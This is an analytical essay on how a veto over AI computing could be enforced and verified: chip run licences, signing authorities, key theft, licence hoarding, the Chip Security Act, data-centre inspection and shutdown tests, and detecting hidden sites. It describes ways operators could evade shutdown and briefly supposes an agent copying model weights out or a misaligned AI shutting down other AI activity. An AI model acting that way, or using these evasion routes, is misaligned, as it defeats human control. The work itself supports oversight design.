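The table combines this with the readiness ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Signed proof of a chip's identity | Exists on the H100 |
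| Checks that the firmware is genuine and not an older version | Exist on the H100 |
| Counters that record how much a chip has computed | Exist on the H100, but the maker designed them for debugging and not to resist tampering |
| Hardware features that a paid licence unlocks | Exist commercially, as in Intel On Demand |
| Locating a chip by signal delay | Demonstrated with H100 chips |
| Run licence in firmware | Proposed, with a detailed design |
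| Security blocks throughout the chip | Proposed; engineers have designed the main component circuits separately |
| Licences that several governments must sign | Proposed, with no prototype |

CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequately secure hardware. Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the firms started in January 2027, the scheme would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

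Firmware would be quicker. In 2024 Petrie thought that a chip maker could produce a proof of concept in three months and deploy a working version within a year. The change would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because a run licence doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. In 2026 Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as an idea without a working prototype. Chip makers have had little commercial reason to build them, so the slow progress may reflect weak demand more than engineering difficulty.

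### How long a refusal takes to work

Suppose a licence allows 90 days of continuous running and the owner renews it only when it runs out. If the authority stops renewing licences on a random day, a chip will keep running for up to 90 days, and for 45 on average. In the first section's example of a 90-day training run, the owner could renew every chip's licence on the first morning and finish the run even if the authority refused all renewals from that afternoon.

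With shorter licences, a refusal takes effect sooner, but an outage at the authority does more damage. The last column below assumes that the chips' expiry times are spread evenly.

| Length of licence | Longest wait for a chip to stop | Average wait | Chips halted by a six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.6% |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 12 hours | 25% |
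| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | All |

With daily licences, an outage that lasts a full day halts every chip in the scheme. If owners instead renew a seven-day licence every day, their chips always have at least six days left and can survive an outage of that length. But a refusal then also takes at least six days to stop them, because the chips receive no new licence in either case.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. That is far too slow for an emergency in which an agent could copy a model's weights to another site in about 13 minutes, so somebody would still have to open the breaker. A run licence is better suited to stopping a training run that has weeks to go, or chips whose operator refuses to cooperate.

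#### Staggered expiry

If every licence in a data centre expires on the same day, the speed of a stop is a matter of luck. The authority can avoid this by staggering the dates. With 19,000 chips on 90-day licences, about 211 would stop each day after a refusal. The computation still done, measured in days of the whole cluster's work, would be

∫₀⁹⁰ (1 − t/90) dt = 45

This is the same as the average without staggering, but the worst case falls from 90 days of work to 45. The training run would lose at least half its computation, and probably more, because its chips depend on one another and the developer would have to reorganise the work as about nine of them stopped running every hour.

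Staggering the expiry dates does almost nothing to stop inference. Thirteen chips were enough to hold the trillion-weight model in that illustration, and the last thirteen licences would all expire in the final hour and a half of the 90 days. To keep the model running until then, the operator would only have to move it to the chips whose licences expire last.

#### The burden of frequent renewal

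Very short licences are also hard to support on existing chips. The firmware design keeps a permanent record of used licences, and Petrie thinks current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year working life needs licences that last 18 days on average. With 20 spare bits, they would need to average 91 days, or about three months. Signing a fresh random number for each renewal would avoid this limit.

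The authority would have to sign a very large number of licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand security blocks that renew their licences twice a day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The authority would in effect be running a large online service that most advanced computing depended on.

### Several signatures

A single signing authority could abuse its power, lose its key or break down. Petrie therefore suggests that several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, sign each licence. In the earlier calculation, keyholders voted to stop a system, but here each signature helps keep the chips running. If all five authorities must sign, any one can stop the chips by refusing.

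Any one of the five authorities can also stop the chips by accident. If each authority's service is available 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, all five are available only 95 per cent of the time. If any three signatures are enough, the system fails only about one time in 100,000. But a thief would then need only three keys instead of five, and three authorities would have to refuse to sign to stop the chips deliberately.

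Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, the lowest grade, and lists as an open question what should happen when a signatory does not respond. If silence counts as refusal, one government's computer failure can look like a veto, but if it counts as consent, an attacker can remove a government's veto by preventing it from responding.

### Stolen keys, hoarded licences and tampering

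Someone who steals the signing key can issue unlimited valid licences, and the off-switch stops working for every chip that accepts that key. Petrie recommends storing the key in specialised hardware, requiring a quorum of signers, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft doesn't affect them all. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit and nobody can change it later, so the authority presumably couldn't replace a stolen key on chips it had already approved. In the firmware design, an update could replace the key, but the chip maker's own signing key then becomes a target, because whoever has it can install firmware that lacks the licensing check.

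Destroying the keys would be just as serious. If an attacker deleted every copy, the chips could never get another licence and would be useless. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup would also need guarding.

Owners could also save up licences. In the firmware version, a licence limits the amount of work a chip can do but has no expiry date, so it stays valid until used. An owner who left half of its chips idle for a year could collect a year's licences for them, then run those chips for a year after the authority stopped signing. To prevent this, the authority could require signed evidence from each chip that it had used its last licence before issuing it another. The random-number design makes licences harder to store, but as Petrie describes it, each new licence adds to the chip's remaining allowance, so a powered but idle chip could build up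 a reserve unless the designers capped it. The waiting times in the table hold only if owners can't save up licences.

Physical tampering is harder to assess because it depends on who attempts it. Ansari distinguishes between companies trying to avoid fees or reporting, well-funded groups outside government, and states. Companies would mostly look for firmware flaws, which existing protections can address in principle. Well-funded groups could use commercially available tools to disturb a chip while it checks a licence or to learn secrets from its power use. States could edit a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible. Ansari thinks a state is more dangerous if it can insert a back door during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

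Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room in each block for defences against such attacks. Ansari recommends requiring evidence of tampering, so that inspectors can detect an attack afterwards, rather than absolute protection. Petrie's stated goal is also limited, to preventing the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. That threshold is sensible for preventing a large training run, but much too high if the danger is a stolen model that runs on thirteen chips.

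### Chips without the feature

Withholding licences would not stop chips that can run without one. A firmware update could add the licence requirement to some existing chips, and Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it or make it a condition of future purchases. Owners who intend to evade a stop would be the least likely to comply. The security blocks can't be added to a finished chip, so older chips would remain outside that scheme until they wore out or became obsolete.

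Manufacturers outside the scheme are a bigger problem in the long run. The scheme is conceivable only because a few companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel, make the most advanced chips. CNAS therefore argues that only a few allied countries would need to coordinate. But China is building its own chip industry, and Ansari reports assessments ranging from "generations behind" in key areas to near parity with recent Western designs. A licence requirement would give buyers another reason to choose Chinese chips. Ansari also warns that developing and spreading the technology may take about as long as manufacturing remains this concentrated.

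*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes that chips require periodic authorisation. It says such features would supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work, but does not claim they would be perfectly secure. Imperfect security is reasonable for export controls, which can succeed even if some chips get through, but a veto over a dangerous model that is already trained has to meet a stricter standard.

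### The dispute over built-in controls

CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that in the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that the company's chips contained kill switches, spyware or back doors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

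In its denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA also told American policymakers not to require such features. It called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide encryption while preserving government access through stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the built-in government access damaged users' confidence.

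CNAS had already answered part of Nvidia's objection in 2024. It argues that operating licences need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and compares them to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Nvidia's complaint about controls that work "without user knowledge and consent" doesn't apply to a licence whose terms the buyer knows. Nvidia also lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the products that contain its chips, but CNAS would apply licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips. The Clipper comparison is only partly apt, because Clipper's stored keys gave access to private messages, while a licence-signing key only permits a chip to run.

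Nvidia's objection to a single point of failure is much stronger. Spreading thousands of security blocks across a chip protects it against physical attack, but all of them depend on the same signers. An attacker could shut down a country's AI industry without stealing a key, by blocking renewals until the licences ran out. This would be far easier with daily licences than with quarterly ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) supports building an off-switch, but lists as an open question how to protect it from human hackers or from a misaligned AI that shuts down other AI activities.

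Better engineering can't remove China's suspicion, because a Chinese data centre that needed American signatures would depend on the US government's goodwill every time its licences ran out. For this reason, Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a frequent model for AI inspections, has no power to switch off a country's nuclear plants. Proponents suggest requiring signatures from several governments. But if the United States and China both had to sign, each could stop the other's chips, and neither has shown any sign of accepting that.

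### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Governments and chip makers have made more progress on finding chips than on stopping them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with signed proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

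An authority could combine this with a run licence and refuse to renew a chip that had left its approved country. Nvidia's current tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, can show where a chip is but can't disable it, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The software was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would be compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia gave no date for enforcement and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence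 obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

The announcement came as Congress was preparing to require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips for export (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A version from that August allowed a year (House Rules Committee, 2025). A July draft, also from the House Rules Committee, would have counted periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", so an exporter could have complied without new technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

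By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass that package, as they have done with the defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland says the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location features could make the chips less secure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that these features could reduce the burden on honest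 owners by letting them prove that their chips had not been diverted.

As reported, the Chip Security Act would give nobody the power to stop a chip, and its tracking rule would not apply to a data centre in Virginia. But the version the House committee approved also told the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The study could consider run licences, though Congress would probably need to pass another law to require them on chips used in the United States.

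## What inspectors could physically check

Today's AI chips do not need a licence to run, so for now a veto depends on breakers, cables and the people who operate them. Inspectors have to visit the building to find out whether these would work. The fourth premise is that they can do this without relying on the operator's word. Following one visit from start to finish is a good way to test that premise.

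In the earlier example, a building holds 19,000 chips training a trillion-weight model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue of methods by two MIRI researchers, estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. That is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the surrounding equipment, so this building would draw about 25 megawatts. Suppose the operator has divided the chips into 19 blocks of 1,000, and each block has its own breakers.

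No published protocol appears to cover the whole visit. Some steps have long precedents, while others were pieced together for this example from several proposals.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Compare a random sample of chips with the declared inventory | Existing inspection practice |
| Examine seals and camera footage | Existing practice in arms control and in data centres |
| Trace every power path to the servers | Ordinary electrical work, put to a new use |
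| Send an authenticated stop order | Construction; the British amendment NC12 proposed exercises of this kind, but without outside inspectors |
| Watch a randomly chosen block shut down | Construction; Barnett describes inspectors confirming that chips are off, but not a random test |
| Confirm the shutdown by power and heat | Proposed by Scher and Thiergart |
| Supervise the restart | Construction |

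### Counting the chips

Before the visit, the operator declares each chip's identity and its place in the building. Once inside, the inspectors draw entries from the list at random and go to look at those chips. If a fraction f of the chips is missing or altered, the probability that n checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a sound chip, and the inspectors find nothing only if all n checks land on sound chips.

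| Share missing or altered | Chips affected, out of 19,000 | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,900 | about 30 |
| 1% | 190 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 19 | about 3,000 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on how many chips the building holds, so 300 would do just as well for 100,000 chips. But 1 per cent of a larger building is more chips, and for some dangers the number missing matters more than the share. Losing 190 of 19,000 chips would hardly affect a training run, but those 190 could run 14 copies of the finished model, at 13 chips each. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 13 chips had gone, inspectors would need to check about 3,900, a fifth of the building. The formula gives about 4,400 because it allows for checking the same chip twice. A sample of a few hundred is therefore good evidence about training capacity but poor evidence about inference.

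The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered chip. If inspectors recognise only half of those they examine, they need twice as many checks. Reading a printed serial number would be quick, but Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary. A better check is to send the chip a new random number and have it return a reply signed with a private key stored inside it. The H100 has such a key, but nobody outside Nvidia can be sure that a state that has the chip couldn't extract the key.

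Inspectors could also use adhesive glitter and photographs, a cheap method mentioned in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025). The flakes settle in a pattern that is very hard to reproduce, so an inspector can photograph it on one visit and compare it on the next.

A sample drawn from the operator's list can reveal missing chips but not extra ones. To look for extra chips, the inspectors would also pick rack positions at random and identify whatever they found there. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the building's power draw with what the declared chips should use, but a comparison accurate to 2 per cent could still leave half a megawatt unexplained, enough for about 380 chips. The comparison is even harder when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

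Operators may object that inspectors will learn their secrets. Harack and colleagues think this unlikely, because inspectors walking through a data centre would mostly see the layout, hardware and connections they came to check. They point out that American and Soviet inspectors worked at far more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The objection is more serious where AI chips share a building with military equipment, so they advise states to keep the two apart.

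### Seals, cameras and cables

A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a door or cabinet since the last visit, but it doesn't keep anyone out. For a veto, the most important seals would be on the breaker cabinets, the power meters and the equipment that receives a stop order, because tampering there could disable the stop without moving any chips. Technicians have to replace failed parts, so a broken seal doesn't prove cheating. The operator would need to log each repair, and the inspectors would re-examine whatever the technicians had touched.

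Data centres already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect international inspectors to install their own and point them at the chips, to see if anyone removes or adds a chip or changes the network links. The inspectors could also monitor the entrances jointly with the operator, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants under the 1987 INF Treaty. Scher and Thiergart think this could be in place within two years.

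The electrical inspection should start at the servers and work outwards. Many servers have two power supplies on separate paths, so opening the breaker on one path leaves them running on the other. The inspectors would follow both paths back through the batteries to the generators, any on-site turbines and the grid, and note which breaker separates each source from the servers. They would also check the racks for capacitors, which can keep the servers running briefly.

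Wiring plans may omit a cable, by mistake or on purpose. An energy balance can help find it. Power entering a block through the known paths should equal the power its servers use plus a small loss in the equipment between them. If the servers use more than the known paths deliver, there is another source. Inspectors need meters on both sides of the batteries for this check.

### Stopping one block

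An operator choosing which block to shut down would pick one that works, but if an inspector from a rival state chose, the operator might suspect that the inspector had picked the block doing the most valuable work. They can avoid both problems with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Each side picks a number from 1 to 19 and gives the other a commitment to it, so neither can change its number after seeing the other's. They then reveal the numbers and add them, subtracting 19 if the total is above 19. If the inspector picked 7 and the operator picked 15, the total is 22 and they test block 3.

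The office that holds the veto should send the order over the line it would use in an emergency. The order names the block and, like a run licence, carries a signature and a new serial number, so that nobody can forge or reuse it. Inspectors at both ends record when the office sends the order, when the operator acknowledges it and when the power falls. They use these times to measure how long a stop takes to carry out, which is one part of the timeliness condition.

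When the breakers open, the block's load should fall from about 1.3 megawatts to almost nothing. Thirteen chips still running on the block's supply would draw about 17 kilowatts. That is 0.07 per cent of the working building's load, well below what a power comparison can detect, but it would be nearly all the load left on the meter once the breakers are open.

Heat gives a second reading that doesn't depend on the electrical meters. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling system has to remove it. If water carries it away and warms by 10 °C as it passes through the block, the flow needed is

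1,300,000 watts ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 31 kilograms of water a second

where 4,186 joules is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. After the shutdown, the difference in temperature between the water going in and the water coming out should shrink towards zero. A hidden cable could bypass the power meter, but the chips it supplied would still warm the water. The heat reading is slower, because metal and water take time to cool, so it can confirm that a block stopped but not exactly when.

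The inspectors should keep the block off for longer than its batteries could last, with the generators ready to run. Otherwise they might record a successful stop just before a backup supply switched on. Before the restart, they can also check that nobody can restore power without a signed release from the veto holder. If any technician could reverse the stop, the holder would have little control over the operator.

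The restart also provides evidence. As the chips come back on, each can send a signed reply, which inspectors can compare with the inventory for that block. This makes it harder for the operator to pass off cheap equipment that merely draws power as AI chips. A few chips will probably fail to restart. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often need maintenance or fail completely, so inspectors should investigate a missing reply before accusing the operator of cheating.

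One successful test provides little evidence about the other 18 blocks. If a single block has a breaker that won't open, a random test has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If five blocks are faulty, one test has about a 26 per cent chance of finding a fault, and it takes eight tests to raise that chance above 95 per cent. Sampling works badly for a handful of breakers, although it works well for thousands of similar chips, so there is a good case for testing every block.

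Testing every block would use little of the building's computing time. If each block is off for two hours, the building loses the equivalent of two hours of its full computing out of the 2,184 in a quarter, or about 0.1 per cent. The loss is greater if all the chips are working on one training run, because the run may have to wait while any block is off. Testing 19 blocks one after another would then delay the run by 38 hours, or 1.7 per cent of the quarter. The operator could reduce this delay by keeping a spare block or scheduling the visit between runs.

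A rolling test, which stops the blocks one at a time, doesn't reproduce a real emergency, in which all of them would have to stop together. The operator can move a model from a block that is about to stop to one that has already restarted, and customers may never notice. Only a shutdown of the whole building would test whether one order reaches every block, but it would also disconnect 25 megawatts of demand from the grid at once.

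### Proving that chips are off, and proving what they are doing

An inspector can check that a chip is off by disconnecting it and looking at it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips stacked on a table, without power or cooling, instead of mounted in racks. Barnett suggests that if rival states distrusted every other method, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. He treats this as a last resort because it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models.

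Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what running chips are doing. Harack and colleagues report that detailed power measurements from inside a data centre do not reliably reveal the type of work, even when nobody is trying to hide it. An operator who wanted to hide a training run could slow it by 20 per cent to make it resemble inference, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily tolerate that slowdown.

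Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could read the code once while measuring the chips' power use, then compare later measurements with that record. Alternatively, an operator could log its work and let inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of it in a separate data centre that both sides trust. They estimate that such a centre would take one to six years to create, partly because each side would need to be confident that the other had not tampered with the hardware.

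A veto that only shuts chips down avoids most of this difficulty. But the milder a stop is, the harder it is to verify. For example, an inspector with a power meter could not confirm that a company had disabled a single capability, which is one of the milder measures in the AI Kill Switch Act. Nor could the inspector confirm that a company had obeyed an order to stop training while continuing to serve customers.

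Inspectors might be able to physically check a partial stop that makes large training runs impractical but still lets chips serve customers. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into small groups, of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Groups training a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, while a group serving customers only needs to receive and send text. Suppose each group's outside link carries ten million bits a second, and one update to a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte. Sending that update would take more than nine days, and a training run needs many thousands of them. The same link could carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each.

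Inspectors could verify a limit on network bandwidth by checking the network equipment and leaving cameras to monitor it, without reading any of the operator's code. However, the limit would obstruct legitimate work with images and video. Researchers also keep finding ways to train with smaller and less frequent updates, so someone would have to reset the limit as methods improved.

### What three groups of experts think is feasible

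Scher and Thiergart give many of the methods in their catalogue a rating and a time estimate. A "high" rating means they know of no major technological hurdle. A "medium" rating means fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing innovation in a year. They assume political will like that of the United States after the September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

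Harack and colleagues make pessimistic technical assumptions, such as that a developer can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They too depend on governments being willing to act. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, includes a wider range of opinion.

| Source | Feasible now or soon | Feasible within years | Doubtful |
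|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip registries, counting chips and satellite images, each within a year | Chip identities that resist forgery (one to three years); tamper-evident chips (one to five) | Reliably finding small secret data centres |
| Harack and colleagues | Checking agreements to pool AI resources | Checking rules on what data centres compute, after about five years of serious effort | Checking detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons |
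| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Checking the amount, use and location of computing power | Verification features built into chips | Hardware verification between rival states, where estimates run from two years to never |

Harack and colleagues also consider agreements to prepare for AI emergencies. They judge computational detection and response to be unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of effort. This counts less against a veto than it may seem to, because the main obstacle they describe is proving which rules a computation has followed, and a breaker works the same way whatever the chips are computing. Their doubts apply more strongly to the evidence someone would use to decide whether to order a stop.

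The UN board's pessimists are likewise thinking mostly of features built into chips. The board also describes power meters that inspectors could add to existing hardware to report each chip's energy use remotely and detect attempted tampering. The meters could not show what a chip was computing, but that hardly matters for a shutdown. They would be among the most useful things to develop for a physically verified veto, since they could also provide evidence between visits.

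All three groups are mainly concerned with agreements between states that may cheat. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments spending billions of dollars to evade inspection. A national regulator visiting a company in its own country has an easier task, because companies are generally more law-abiding and their employees can report them. The first few steps of such a visit seem feasible today. The later steps need no new technology either, but somebody would have to write the procedure and give inspectors a legal right to carry it out.

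### How many inspectors it would take

The yearly burden is the number of sites times four visits times the inspector-days per visit. The inspector-days have to be a guess, because nobody has made such a visit. If two inspectors working together need five minutes per chip, 300 checks take about six inspector-days of eight hours each, and 3,000 checks take about 62. If the seals, cables, shutdown and restart take another 24, a visit with 300 checks takes about 30 inspector-days, or ten people for three days.

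The number of sites to inspect depends on what the veto is meant to cover. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Scher and Thiergart mention a favourable case in which a scheme monitors only the 50 largest data centres. They also cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, though that figure includes sites without AI chips and predates much recent construction. Counting every site that draws more than one megawatt raises the number to thousands or tens of thousands. The table assumes that each inspector can spend 100 days a year on site.

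| Sites | Visits a year | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 60,000 | 600 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 600,000 | 6,000 |

With 3,000 checks per visit, the last two columns would almost triple.

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Quarterly visits to 50 data centres would require 200 inspections a year, more than five times the two countries' combined quota of 36. Visits to 500 would require 2,000, more than 55 times the quota. The comparison overstates the difficulty, because a data centre is less secret than a missile base and a company has less power to refuse entry than a nuclear state. But it suggests that rival governments would bargain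 hard over the number of visits, and that four a year at every site is far more than they have accepted before.

Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect every AI chip in detail at short intervals. At five minutes per chip, checking ten million chips four times a year would take about 8,300 full-time inspectors. A rich government could hire that many people, so cost alone may not rule it out. The disruption of opening so many racks would probably be a greater obstacle. Harack and colleagues would instead have inspectors examine a site fully once, re-examine small parts of it after repairs or when they suspect something, and make random checks.

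Governments could also station inspectors at data centres permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Two residents at each of 50 data centres would make 100 people, compared with 60 for the quarterly visits. Residents could watch their sites all year, but they would still need specialists for the electrical tests.

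### Sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors can visit only the buildings they know about. Scher and Thiergart describe how a government that wanted to secretly train a forbidden model on 100,000 chips might divide them among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, at an extra cost of perhaps 30 per cent. Each site would draw about six megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. Chips' computation per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so after three years a site with the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

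Satellite images can show the construction of a large data centre, and infrared images can show a building that stays at a steady temperature all day because its computers never stop. Neither reliably distinguishes AI chips from other computers. The cooling equipment might identify an AI site, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a capable government could disguise it. They think searching for buildings might work if the concern is sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that otherwise tracking the chips from the factory is better.

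Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. If inspectors know how many chips leave those plants, they can work out how many are unaccounted for by subtracting the ones they have located and the ones that operators have verifiably scrapped. Harack and colleagues see this as one of the main advantages of controlling AI through its hardware, because each chip that inspectors locate leaves one fewer for a secret project.

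If manufacturers have made ten million chips, records that cover 99 per cent of them would still miss 100,000, enough for five clusters of the size in the earlier example. Barnett notes that smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because they may leave no sales records. The records would also miss any chips a country made secretly, though building an advanced factory unnoticed would be very difficult.

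Whistleblowers are another source of evidence. Scher proposes offering them secure channels, rewards, and asylum for themselves and their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The sampling formula also gives a rough idea of when this might work. If 500 people know about a secret site and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If the government picks people so loyal that each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 39 per cent. Harack and colleagues likewise object to relying on interviews, because a state with a lot at stake can staff the project with trusted people and keep witnesses away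 from the inspectors.

A tip is more useful if inspectors can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. It may still deter cheating, but a scheme that depends on finding hidden sites can't rely much on a right that governments hesitate to use. A government may also be unwilling to reveal that it learned of a site from a spy or an intercepted message. Harack and colleagues add that states could abuse such a right to enter places that have nothing to do with AI.

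*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty, would combine all these kinds of evidence with mandatory reporting and monitoring of electricity use. It is right not to rely on any one of them, since a site that hides its power use may still have to buy chips and recruit staff. The combination is most convincing as a check on projects that need tens of thousands of chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s, and a cluster not much larger could run a stolen model.

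### Deleted models and reluctant officials

Inspectors cannot confirm on a site visit that an operator has deleted every copy of a model. Hidden copies are hard to notice, and Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more along the way, so there are many to account for even if nobody hides one. Even with tamper-proof logs, a developer with access to the hardware might recover the weights from physical traces of the computation. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

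A site visit also can't establish whether the veto holder would give a real order. Inspectors could visit the veto holder's office, call the duty officer at three in the morning, ask for a signed test order and time the response, then repeat the exercise with the deputy and the backup key. This might well reveal an expired password or an empty desk, the kinds of fault that go unnoticed for years. But a test order carries almost no risk for the official, while a real one could shut down hospital systems and might later look like a mistake. Airline pilots also practise abandoning bad landing approaches, yet they rarely do it when they should.

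## What a three-month interval catches and misses

An inspector who watches a block of servers shut down knows that the stop worked that day. The fifth premise is that the stop will keep working for the next 91 days or so. In that time, a part can fail by accident, the operator can deliberately disable or evade the stop, or the site and its models can change so much that the old test no longer applies. An interval that works for one of these problems can be useless against another, so each needs its own calculation.

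### Faults that wait for the next test

Engineers who look after safety equipment have a standard estimate for accidental faults. Suppose a breaker develops hidden failures at a rate of λ a year, and inspectors test it every T years and repair any fault at once. The chance that a fault appears in one interval is about λT. It may appear on any day with equal probability, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average share of the time for which the breaker is out of order is therefore

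λT × 1/2 = λT/2

If λ is 0.2 a year, or one fault every five years, the estimate gives these figures:

| Interval between tests | Out of order, on average | Out of order on the day before a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 20% |
| 3 months | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1 month | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Slow repairs add to this downtime. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 30 days to correct a technical defect without penalty. If every repair took that long, the breaker would be out of order for another 1.6 per cent of the time.

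A quarterly test looks fairly good for one breaker but much less good for a whole building. The example data centre in the last section has 19 blocks of 1,000 chips. If each block's stop mechanism fails at this rate, the building will have 3.8 faults a year, or nearly one a quarter. The chance that all 19 blocks would stop is about 65 per cent on an average day and 39 per cent on the day before a visit. One block that keeps running hardly matters if the aim is to halt a training run, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to stop a finished model, because the block's 1,000 chips could run 76 copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier illustration.

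Weekly tests would raise the average chance of stopping the whole building to about 96 per cent. Keeping quarterly tests but adding a second breaker to each block, placed so that opening either one cuts the power, would do slightly better. If the two breakers fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t after a test is (λt)², which averages λ²T²/3 over the interval T. That is 0.08 per cent per block, which gives a 98 per cent chance of stopping all 19. The extra equipment is probably cheaper than thirteen times as many tests.

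The rate of 0.2 is a guess, since nobody has measured how often a stop at an AI data centre fails. Inspectors could replace it with a measured rate fairly quickly. Fifty sites with 19 blocks each would provide 950 block-years of data in the first year, and inspectors would find about 190 faults if the guess is right. If they found only 20, they could visit less often.

### What the test leaves out

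The formula also assumes that the test would reveal any fault. Suppose that it can find only 80 per cent of them, and that the rest stay hidden until engineers overhaul the equipment every five years. The two groups then contribute

0.8 × (λ × 0.25)/2 + 0.2 × (λ × 5)/2 = 0.02 + 0.10

so the stop is out of order 12 per cent of the time, almost five times as much as with a complete test. Most of that comes from the faults that the test can't find, and testing more often does nothing about them.

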